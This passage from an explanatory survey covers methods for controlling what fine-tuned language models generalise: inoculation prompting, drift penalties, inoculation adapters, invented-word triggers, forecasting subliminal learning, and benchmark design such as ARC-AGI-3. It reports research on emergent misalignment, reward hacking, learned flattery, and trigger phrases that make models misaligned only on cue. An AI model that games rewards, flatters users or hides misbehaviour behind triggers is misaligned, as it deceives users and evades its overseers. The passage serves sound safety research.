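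The first test used school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training example, the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model spoke Spanish in normal lower-case text. However, the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, which didn't happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

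In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered about 60 per cent of new questions in Spanish and 40 per cent in French. When trainers put an instruction to speak Spanish before only the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered new questions in French.

The method also works when the unwanted trait is much broader than anything in the examples, as in emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause it. One contained insecure code, another *reward hacking* (getting a good score without doing the task as intended), and the third harmless but eccentric tastes in art and music. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The models still learned what the datasets directly taught, so the model trained on insecure code still wrote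 insecure code.

A trainer may not need to know exactly what is wrong with the data. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code and put a secret trigger phrase in every request for insecure code. The resulting model was misaligned only when the prompt contained the trigger. They largely prevented this by putting the same instruction before every training example, secure or insecure. The instruction described an assistant as evil whenever the prompt contained "an unusual token", but didn't name the trigger.

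AI companies have adopted the technique. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's production training.

### Why would asking for a trait prevent it?

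A forager who knows that a basket of poisonous mushrooms came from beside a polluted stream will blame the stream and conclude little about the mushrooms. Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt works similarly. The prompt already accounts for the trait, so there is less pressure during training to change the weights to produce it.

A simple calculation shows how the pressure depends on the prompt. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to answering in Spanish. Fine-tuning on a Spanish answer reduces the loss $-\ln p$. If *p* depends on an adjustable score *s* through $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, then each step of training pushes the score up in proportion to

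$$-\frac{d}{ds}(-\ln p)=1-p.$$

Without the instruction, *p* might be 0.01, so the push would be 0.99. The instruction might raise *p* to 0.98, which would reduce the push to 0.02, about 50 times weaker. The instruction doesn't mention capital letters, so it doesn't weaken the push towards capitals.

Several of Tan and colleagues' experiments support this account. An instruction worked only if it described the trait. For the insecure code, a general instruction about malice and a specific one about writing code with subtle errors both worked, but a placebo worded much like the specific one, with no mention of errors, had no effect. The researchers also tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on capitalised Spanish. With an inoculation against Spanish, the probability of capitalised English answers soon rose close to 1, while the probability of lower-case Spanish answers levelled off early.

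In the most direct test of this account, researchers taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish under the instruction "You are Bob". The instruction inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. It had not done so before the model learned about Bob. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and the researchers don't know why. Prompts that mention "malice" also work better than prompts that mention only "evil", for unknown reasons. The account therefore seems broadly right, but trainers can't yet use it to choose a prompt's wording.

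Insecure code caused little emergent misalignment when users had requested it for a class, perhaps because the request acted as an accidental inoculation.

The account also implies that the method should fail when the prompt can't produce the trait. Riché and colleagues list several such cases, including abilities the model doesn't yet have and hate speech that its safety training makes it refuse to write. In reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own training answers, asking for bad behaviour can also lead the model to try it more often. Inoculation may also leave a trait tied to the prompt instead of removing it, so related prompts bring it back later.

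### Keeping the model as it was elsewhere

A trainer can instead leave the unwanted trait alone and restrict how much the model changes outside the intended cases. An early version of this idea dealt with user feedback. Someone who tells a model not to use emojis in emails to the boss probably still wants them in messages to friends. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time tended to apply such feedback almost everywhere.

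Their remedy, called C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a small training set. GPT-4 writes some prompts where the feedback applies and some that only look as if it does. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, a request for a queue class in Python is a real case, while a question about good C++ libraries is a near miss. A third group of prompts has nothing to do with the feedback. The model answers all of them, then revises its answers to the real cases in line with the feedback. Training minimises

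$$L_{\text{revised}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{unrelated}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{near miss}}.$$

The first term rewards the revised answers over the originals. The other two keep the model's answers as they were, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly they do so.

Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback. They scored how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, and how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply. Their combined score averages the first number and one minus the second.

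| Method | Improvement where feedback applies | Change where it doesn't | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tune on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Same, plus unchanged answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Reward revised over original answers only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
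| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

A model that ignored all feedback would score 0.50, so most of these methods were only slightly better than doing nothing, and one was worse. C3PO greatly reduced unwanted changes but made the model somewhat less obedient. Current models follow instructions far better than Mistral-7B did, so the absolute figures matter mainly as history, but there is still a trade-off between learning a lesson and limiting it to the cases where it applies.

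A *drift penalty* applies the same idea to the model's probabilities. The trainer collects some examples of behaviour that should stay the same and minimises

$$\text{task loss}+\beta D,$$

where *D* measures how far the model's probabilities on those examples have moved from the original model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in one common form is

$$D=\sum_y p_0(y)\ln\frac{p_0(y)}{p(y)}.$$

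Here $p_0$ is the original model's probability of answer *y*, and $p$ is the new model's. *D* is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If the original model gave two answers probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and the new model gives both 50 per cent, *D* is about 0.37.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared a drift penalty with six other methods. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medicine, using about 300 examples of good behaviour. Simply mixing these examples into the training data did not help, because the model learned to behave well on them but misbehaved elsewhere as before. The two best methods were applying the drift penalty to the same examples and training the model to prefer good answers to bad ones on the same prompts.

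A second experiment trained a small model, Gemma-2b, on exercises about greatest common divisors. In some of them, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model became better at arithmetic but also began to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. Always agreeing had fitted every such example, just as "go right" fitted every CoinRun level. To counter this, the researchers added examples of the model correcting mistakes about capital cities. The drift penalty looked promising here too, but the top-ranked method was one that removes the part of each training step that would affect the good examples. This ranking is weak evidence because the 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, even with six training runs per method.

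The effect of the drift penalty depended heavily on which examples it protected. Only protecting corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. To use a drift penalty, the trainer must therefore guess roughly where the unwanted lesson will appear.

Riché and colleagues found the drift penalty much less effective. Across their nine experiments, it did worst overall of the methods they compared, although they chose the best of three penalty strengths each time. The medical experiment rewarded containing the lesson, whereas Riché and colleagues wanted to contain one trait and let another spread, and a penalty on all change restrains both traits alike. Stephan and colleagues had run into a milder form of this problem. When they replaced their constraint with a stricter one that matched the original model's full probabilities, the model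 followed the feedback much less well.

### Supplying the trait without words

If inoculation works because the prompt already supplies the trait, something other than a prompt could supply it too. *Preventative steering*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the model's internal activity. As Riché and colleagues describe it, the trainer finds a direction in that activity that corresponds to the unwanted trait, pushes the model along it during fine-tuning, and stops afterwards. *Concept ablation* instead removes the unwanted concept from the model's activity during training.

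Riché and colleagues supply the trait with extra weights, which they call an *inoculation adapter*. An adapter is a small set of weights that a trainer adds to a model and can later detach. They first train one adapter, *A*, on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze it and train a second adapter, *B*, on the mixed data. If $W_0$ stands for the original weights, then the model uses

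$$W_0+A+B$$

during training and $W_0+B$ afterwards. Since *A* already produces the unwanted trait, *B* has less reason to learn it.

In one experiment, the training answers were in French, with every letter shifted along the alphabet by an amount that depended on its position in the word, so that "le" became "sm". The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to learn the cipher. No prompt could make the model use a cipher it had never learned, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning this one. With an adapter that supplied the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though every French word it saw in training was encoded.

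Two other cases were similar. In one, a model had to learn to write in capitals without learning hate speech. In the other, a model without instruction training had to learn to write in capitals without learning to flatter. Preventative steering succeeded in two of the three cases. The adapters did well in all three, though they only partly suppressed the flattery.

Across all nine experiments, spanning five model families, the plain adapter suppressed unwanted traits most strongly but lost more of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Two variants use adjustable gates to weaken the adapter where it interferes. One kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering while suppressing the unwanted trait more, and the other kept about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. However, the confidence intervals were wide, results varied greatly between experiments,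 and Riché and colleagues say the size of any advantage is uncertain.

Two controls support the explanation. An adapter with random weights had no effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the right adapter did. But the unrelated adapter weakened both traits somewhat, so part of the effect may come from training under conditions that later change. In Africa and Holmes's own comparison, on reckless advice about extreme sports, the plain adapter eliminated the wanted trait. The method suppresses traits well, but trainers can't yet rely on it to suppress only the unwanted one.

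### A few clean examples

Inoculating every example has a drawback, because the model is then never trained on the wanted trait without the request for the unwanted one. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with *stratified inoculation*. They set aside the small share of examples that show only the wanted trait, train on these clean examples more often under a variety of ordinary prompts, and inoculate the rest.

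In their main version, 5 per cent of the examples were clean, and repeating them raised their share of what the model saw to 25 per cent. They compared the result with plain inoculation in six pairs of traits, such as French with capitals and historical background with dangerous sports advice. On average, stratified inoculation kept more of the wanted trait. It reduced the unwanted trait in all six pairs and emergent misalignment in the three that involved harmful advice. Repetition alone didn't explain the gain, since plain inoculation with the same repeated examples did worse. Training only on the clean 5 per cent avoided the unwanted trait but taught much less of the wanted one.

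The trainer still has to decide which examples are clean. Treating a flawed example as clean made the unwanted trait considerably more common, but treating a clean example as flawed made hardly any difference. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, the trainer should therefore label an example clean only when very confident, even if this leaves few clean examples. Repeating a clean 5 per cent protected about as well as 25 or 50 per cent distinct clean examples without repetition.

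### Invented words

Stratified inoculation doesn't stop users from asking for the unwanted trait in plain English. Africa and Holmes request the trait with a word that users can't type. They add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using about 1,000 pairs of answers with and without the trait. In one task, the model picks which of two answers contains more of whatever the word stands for. The word is then the whole inoculation prompt, and the trainer deletes the word before releasing the model.

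On the extreme-sports data, a Qwen model trained with stratified inoculation gave misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time when given the English request, compared with only 0.1 per cent for one trained with the invented word. The wanted trait survived in Qwen and Gemma models, though an OLMo model lost part of it. The invented-word method also worked for reward hacking but failed for flattery and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides the unwanted trait behind an input that users can't reach rather than deleting it. *Gradient routing*, which sends unwanted learning into separate weights and deletes those weights, let less of the unwanted trait through but kept less of the wanted one in Qwen and Gemma.

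Trainers can also combine the two main approaches by using midtraining to give an invented word its meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents saying that AI systems may misbehave for research purposes in a "quarantine" setting but behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice under prompts that placed it in quarantine. Outside quarantine, risky answers fell from 49 to 21 per cent, and misalignment on other topics fell from 41 to 17 per cent. The same prompts had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents, so the effect depended on them. Even documents about other kinds of misbehaviour helped reduce risky answers.

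But plain inoculation prompting worked better against risky advice and about as well against broader misalignment, and it did not require 300 million tokens of special documents. The benefit of those documents also did not reliably carry over to models with 30 and 550 billion weights from the same family. For traits that a model can already produce on request, it is still hard to do better than a prompt of one English sentence.

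### Predicting the lesson before training

All these methods except the drift penalty require the trainer to describe the unwanted trait, and the drift penalty requires some idea of where the trait will show up. Some datasets give no hint of the trait they will teach. Models can pick up a fondness for pandas or for Ronald Reagan from examples that mention neither, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such lessons before training on the data.

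Their method uses the untrained model's own internal activity. The model reads each of the *n* training examples, and the researchers average its internal state $h_i$ at the end of each one:

$$\bar h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i.$$

They then ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of this average to its activity *a* while it answers, so that the activity becomes

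$$a+\alpha\bar h.$$

If the answers shift towards pandas, the prediction is that training on the data would also shift them that way. The operation is much like the one in preventative steering, but here it is used to predict the effect of training.

The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target, in per cent, for four datasets that human readers and GPT-4o had found harmless.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
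|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions were good. The third had the right direction but missed that the change would be near-total, and the fourth had the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. They correctly predicted a rise for each, but they expected the dataset of secure code to cause only the third-largest rise, when in fact it caused the largest.

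A forecast took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning the same model. Forecasts are therefore fast enough to run on many candidate datasets, and even a rough warning could be useful when keyword searches and human readers find nothing. But the results depend a good deal on the strength $\alpha$ of the added signal, and the researchers reported the best result from a range of strengths. Someone with a new dataset would have no trained model to check their choice of strength against.

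Every example in the Reagan dataset carried the bias, and an average over as few as four of them was enough to predict the direction of the change. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested datasets in which only some examples carry a bias. The 164 crew assignments that conflicted with the rest would barely change an average over all 8,192, though they were enough to reverse the charter model's behaviour.

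## How can the choice of generalisations be tested?

To find out which of two rules a learner has picked up, a tester can train it on examples that fit both rules and then give it cases where the rules give different answers. For the mushroom learner, a red, mild-smelling mushroom is poisonous by the colour rule and safe by the smell rule. The experiments with the CoinRun coin, the cheese preferences and the shipping crews all use this design.

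A single test case can leave it unclear which rule a learner follows. A learner that calls a red, mild mushroom poisonous may be following "red" or "red or bitter", and testing it on a brown, bitter mushroom can distinguish the two. The tester should also train a second copy of the learner on examples where only smell predicts poison. If that copy can't learn the smell rule, the first copy may have relied on colour because it couldn't detect smell well, not because it preferred colour. Repeating the training with different random seeds also helps, since D'Amour and colleagues found that image networks that differed only in their seed had different faults.

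### Rules nobody thought of

The tester has to know the rival rules in advance. With eight kinds of mushroom this is easy, because testing the four unseen kinds is enough to identify which of the 16 consistent hypotheses the learner follows. With 40 yes/no features there are about a trillion possible cases, so the tester can try only a tiny share and has to guess which ones matter. A learner may also follow a wrong rule that agrees with the intended one on every case the tester tries. Even a test that exposes a wrong rule may not identify it. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin did not distinguish between "go right" and "reach the wall".

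Riché and colleagues looked for unexpected rules in models trained with inoculation prompts, which request the unwanted trait during training. They tried prompts that should not bring the trait back. These prompts negated the training instruction, copied its sentence structure with harmless content, shared its keywords, or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds brought back unwanted behaviour, apparently because the models had linked the trait to the instruction's form and vocabulary as well as its meaning. The plain inoculation adapters, which supply the trait through removable weights, added no such triggers.

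The researchers also automated the search. An auditing model held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several fine-tuned models. It had a description of the unwanted trait but could not ask for it directly. The researchers kept the 50 prompts that drew the most worrying answers from each model, then tested every model on the combined set. The adapter models did no worse on these prompts than the original model. This is weak evidence that no hidden triggers remain, as Riché and colleagues acknowledge, because an auditor can only find triggers that it tries.

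### Choosing a model for conditions without data

Suppose a forager has several trained models and must choose one for a wood that nobody has sampled. Cross-validation compares the models on familiar woods, where the colour rule may look best. *Domain generalisation* is the study of this problem. A learner trains on data from several sources, called domains, and must then predict in a new one. For example, it might train on photographs and drawings, then have to recognise objects in cartoons.

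By 2020 researchers had published more than 30 specialised methods for this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, complained that many of these studies didn't explain how they had chosen their final models, so some researchers might have used the test data to choose. They argued that choosing a model is itself a learning problem and needs an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. They compared three ways of choosing:

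- **Pooled validation** holds back part of the data from every training domain and picks the model that does best on it. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leaving a domain out** trains without one domain at a time and picks the settings that do best on the missing ones. It assumes that all the domains, including the new one, come from a common source, much like Baxter's environment of tasks.
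- **Oracle selection** picks the model that does best on held-back data from the new domain. Nobody could do this in practice without data from that domain, so it serves only as a comparison.

Pooled validation can fail if, for example, poisonous mushrooms grow under oaks in one wood, beeches in another and pines in a third. A learner that memorises which tree they grow under in each wood will do well on mushrooms held back from the same woods. Testing it on a wood left out of training reveals the problem, because it hasn't learned which trees to avoid there.

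Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images. Plain training, which minimises errors across all the training domains, averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy on new domains with pooled validation. With each way of choosing a network, none of the eight specialised methods beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. Their plain training also outperformed earlier published results, probably because they used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully.

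One collection of coloured digits shows how much the choice matters. The relation between colour and label changes from one domain to another. *Invariant risk minimisation* is a specialised method designed to find features whose relation to the label stays the same in every domain, so it should suit this problem well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the new domain.

| Way of choosing the model | Plain training | Invariant risk minimisation |
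|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leaving a domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle selection | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The specialised method can produce a model that is nearly 12 points better, but this advantage appears only when the researchers use data from the new domain to choose the model. A study that used such data without saying so would have reported a large success for the method.

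Validating on a left-out domain did worse than pooled validation, even though it seems more realistic. With plain training, the average gap was 3.2 points, and about four-fifths of it came from the coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that each method depends on an assumption nobody can test in advance, and they don't conclude that pooled validation is the right one.

D'Amour and colleagues showed later in 2020 that the problem remains even when there are no settings left to choose, because the ordinary test could not have identified the best of their 50 networks. The most reliable remedy is therefore to get some data from the new conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect a few labelled ones.

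### Methods that succeed by blocking everything

Tests of selective generalisation have a different weakness. If a study measures only the unwanted trait, setting the size of the training steps to zero gives the best score, because the model then learns nothing.

Measuring a narrow wanted trait as well doesn't fully solve this. In Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment, for example, a method that stops every trait from spreading would look excellent, because no trait was meant to spread. Riché and colleagues argue that trainers rarely want to stop all spreading in practice. Someone who teaches a model to cite academic sources in medical answers probably wants it to cite them elsewhere too.

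Their remedy is to use two traits that would both spread after ordinary fine-tuning, such as answering in French and giving misaligned answers. Let *W* be how strongly the trained model shows the wanted trait in new situations, and *U* how strongly it shows the unwanted one. The score is

$$\frac{W-W_0}{W_{\text{clean}}-W_0}-\frac{U-U_0}{U_{\text{mixed}}-U_0}.$$

$W_0$ and $U_0$ are the original model's values. $W_{\text{clean}}$ comes from a model trained on examples with only the wanted trait, and $U_{\text{mixed}}$ from one trained normally on examples with both traits. The researchers limit each fraction to between 0 and 1.

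Suppose the original model shows neither trait. Clean training makes it answer in French 90 per cent of the time, and ordinary training on the mixed data makes it misaligned 40 per cent of the time. A method that leads to 72 per cent French and 8 per cent misalignment scores 72/90 − 8/40 = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A method that blocks all learning scores 0 − 0 = 0, and ordinary fine-tuning that picks up both traits in full also scores 1 − 1 = 0.

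The score does not account for incoherence or changes of prompt. A model that produces gibberish shows little of any trait, so Riché and colleagues measured coherence separately. They also warn that training with a fixed prompt and testing without it can weaken any trait, even one the prompt never mentioned. The change of prompt may therefore explain part of a method's apparent success.

Their confidence intervals for misalignment are probably too narrow as well. They sampled ten answers to each of 48 questions and treated the 480 answers as independent. If a model always answered a given question the same way, there would be only 48 independent observations, and the intervals should be about three times as wide.

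### When history is worthless

A learner that chooses well should also recognise when there is no pattern to extend. A *zero-information control* tests this by making the future independent of the past while keeping everything else the same. For example, a tester could keep the same mushrooms and the same share of poisonous ones but label each mushroom at random. The learner should then gain nothing from its history. If its results still improve with experience, the improvement must come from something else, such as leaked answers.

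Yuhang Sun (2026), in *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, used this control in a simulated maze of concentric rings, where a ball rolls through gates that may open or close between visits. The state of the gates in one ring helps to predict the state in the next. The two states match with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the information that one gives about the other is

$$I=1-H(\varepsilon)\ \text{bits},\qquad H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

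This is about 0.53 bits when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and zero when $\varepsilon=0.5$. A predictor that relies on this relation can be right at most a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the time.

Sun's learner counts how often neighbouring rings have matched and pools the counts from the whole maze. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, its accuracy rose from 56.4 per cent without history to 89.8 per cent after 64 episodes, just below the limit of 90 per cent. Its route corrections fell from 1.74 to 0.41 per episode. When Sun left one pair of rings out of the training, the learner still reached 89.8 per cent on that pair. Learners that stored separate memories for each place stayed at about 56.6 per cent, so the pooled learner had learned a relation that applied beyond the places it had trained on.

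Sun then weakened the pattern in steps. Accuracy fell with the limit $1-\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon=0.5$ it stayed near 50 per cent however many episodes the learner had seen. This is good evidence that the earlier gains came from the pattern. Another control checked whether the learner overreacted to change. In 15 episodes where a gate changed but the best route stayed the same, the memory made no difference to the time taken. In 15 others where the planned route was no longer open, the memory cut the average time from 42.3 to 34.7 seconds.

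But Sun built the pattern into the maze and designed the memory to look for exactly that pattern. The learner only had to estimate one probability, so the experiment doesn't show that a learner could choose among several rules in this way.

Accuracy is also a weak measure in the control, where the answers are coin tosses. Any guess is right half the time, so a learner that confidently follows a false pattern scores the same 50 per cent as one that has recognised the noise. The tester can tell them apart by letting them decline to answer. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and declining loses 0.2, a learner that keeps guessing loses an average of 0.5 points per case, while one that recognises the noise and declines loses 0.2. Recognising the noise may take a while, and even a good learner will sometimes see a pattern at first, because ten coin tosses have an 11 per cent chance of giving at least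 eight heads or at least eight tails.

### How efficiently does a learner find the rule?

Two foragers may both judge 95 per cent of mushrooms correctly, one after seeing 20 mushrooms and the other after 20,000. A third may do as well on the first day by bringing a field guide. Their scores are equal, but the first forager is much better at learning. François Chollet proposed in 2019 that researchers should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system gains skill, given the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. A test of skill alone doesn't measure this, because developers can obtain almost any skill by supplying enough training data or writing the answer into the program.

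The first test of this idea was Chollet's set of ARC puzzles, some of which Zweiger and colleagues used to test SEAL. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the newest version, which uses games instead. The player sees a coloured grid and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The designers control for prior knowledge by using only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that things fall, and by leaving out words, numbers and cultural symbols.

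The test measures experience by counting actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI system takes, the score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes 20 actions where people take ten scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, because they require players to combine what they learned earlier. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished at the first attempt. The claim that people can solve every game therefore doesn't mean that every person can.

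The foundation wanted to measure how well systems learn new games, so it had to prevent them from preparing for the games in its test. It believes developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on so many ARC-like puzzles that the older tests no longer required much adaptation. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the numbering wasn't in the prompt. The new test has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the foundation designed to differ from the public games.

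Software written by hand to help a model can distort the result as much as training can. Researchers built such software around a few of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from zero to 97.1 per cent. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the software.

At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. An analysis of 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 found that the models often mistook a new game for an old one. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout because it seemed to have bricks and a paddle, but the game was about combining keys. The model chose its generalisation because the games looked alike, and wasted its actions on the wrong rules.

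Scores have risen very quickly since then, but they depend on how the tester runs the model. In the *standard* set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The *adapted* set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the adapted one in September 2026. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with the adapted set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*) and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

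According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts adapted set-ups if they use general settings available to all customers and contain no knowledge of the test. The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra then mostly reflects memory. The model can find the rules of every game if it keeps its earlier reasoning, but it often fails or wastes actions if it has to rely on notes.

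These scores show that current models can choose the right generalisation in an unfamiliar game from very little experience. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and ARC Prize found that it described the mechanics of each game in compact logical rules. False analogies held back GPT-5.5 in the spring, but that limit evidently did not last.

The scores are less informative about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because they count only actions within a game and leave out everything the model learned in training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private test of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, in which Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move. That game used common mechanics. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor,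 even though it had scored far higher than that model on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, but the test can't confirm this.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader objection that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) examines a related weakness in the original ARC puzzles by testing whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it on closely related tasks.

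Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that ARC Prize itself describes its games as closed and deterministic. In a deterministic game a rule always exists, so the player never has to ask whether a regularity was just luck. A model could therefore get a perfect score without ever recognising a situation in which it should not generalise.

### A scorecard for a learner that chooses its own strategy

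A fuller test has to combine several of these measurements. Suppose three learners enter the wood where smell is the true sign of poison, and each judges 1,000 mushrooms, 800 from the four familiar kinds and 200 from unfamiliar kinds for which colour and smell indicate different answers. The learner finds out the right answer after each mushroom. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining to answer.

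The colour learner judges every mushroom by colour. The notebook learner answers only for familiar kinds. The selector starts like the notebook learner but keeps checking its rules against the answers, and it can change strategy. Suppose that on unfamiliar kinds it declines to answer 40 times, judges 150 mushrooms correctly by smell, and judges 10 wrongly by colour.

The tester then repeats the test with labels decided by coin toss. A learner that always declined would now lose 200. The colour learner answers every time and loses about 500. The notebook learner answers 800 times and loses about 440. If the selector answers 100 times before it gives up, it loses about 230.

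| Measurement | Colour learner | Notebook learner | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret against the smell rule | 200 | 40 | 18 |
| Coverage (% of mushrooms judged) | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Selective risk (% of judgements wrong) | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Wanted minus unwanted spread | −1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Loss above always declining, random labels | 300 | 240 | 30 |

The smell rule loses nothing here, so each learner's regret equals its total loss. Regret also depends on which strategies the tester includes. Without the smell rule, the notebook would be the best strategy on the list, and the selector's regret would be 18 − 40 = −22.

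The tester can also make the selector answer the cases it declined, to see whether it declined the right ones. If it gets 20 of its 40 declined mushrooms wrong, declining them lost 8 points but avoided losing 20.

The fourth row applies the idea behind Riché and colleagues' score to the 200 unfamiliar mushrooms. Each entry is the share of mushrooms that the learner judges by smell (the wanted rule) minus the share that it judges by colour (the unwanted rule). The notebook learner has perfect selective risk but scores zero, because it applies neither rule to these mushrooms.

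A learner that declined every mushroom would have zero regret in the last row but 200 in the first, as bad as the colour learner. The tester therefore has to run the same learner, with the same settings, in both the wood with a pattern and the wood without one.

The designer also shouldn't see the results until the learner is final. Someone who built 20 selectors and published the one with the best results would be using oracle selection, and would need to test that selector in a new wood to find out how good it is.
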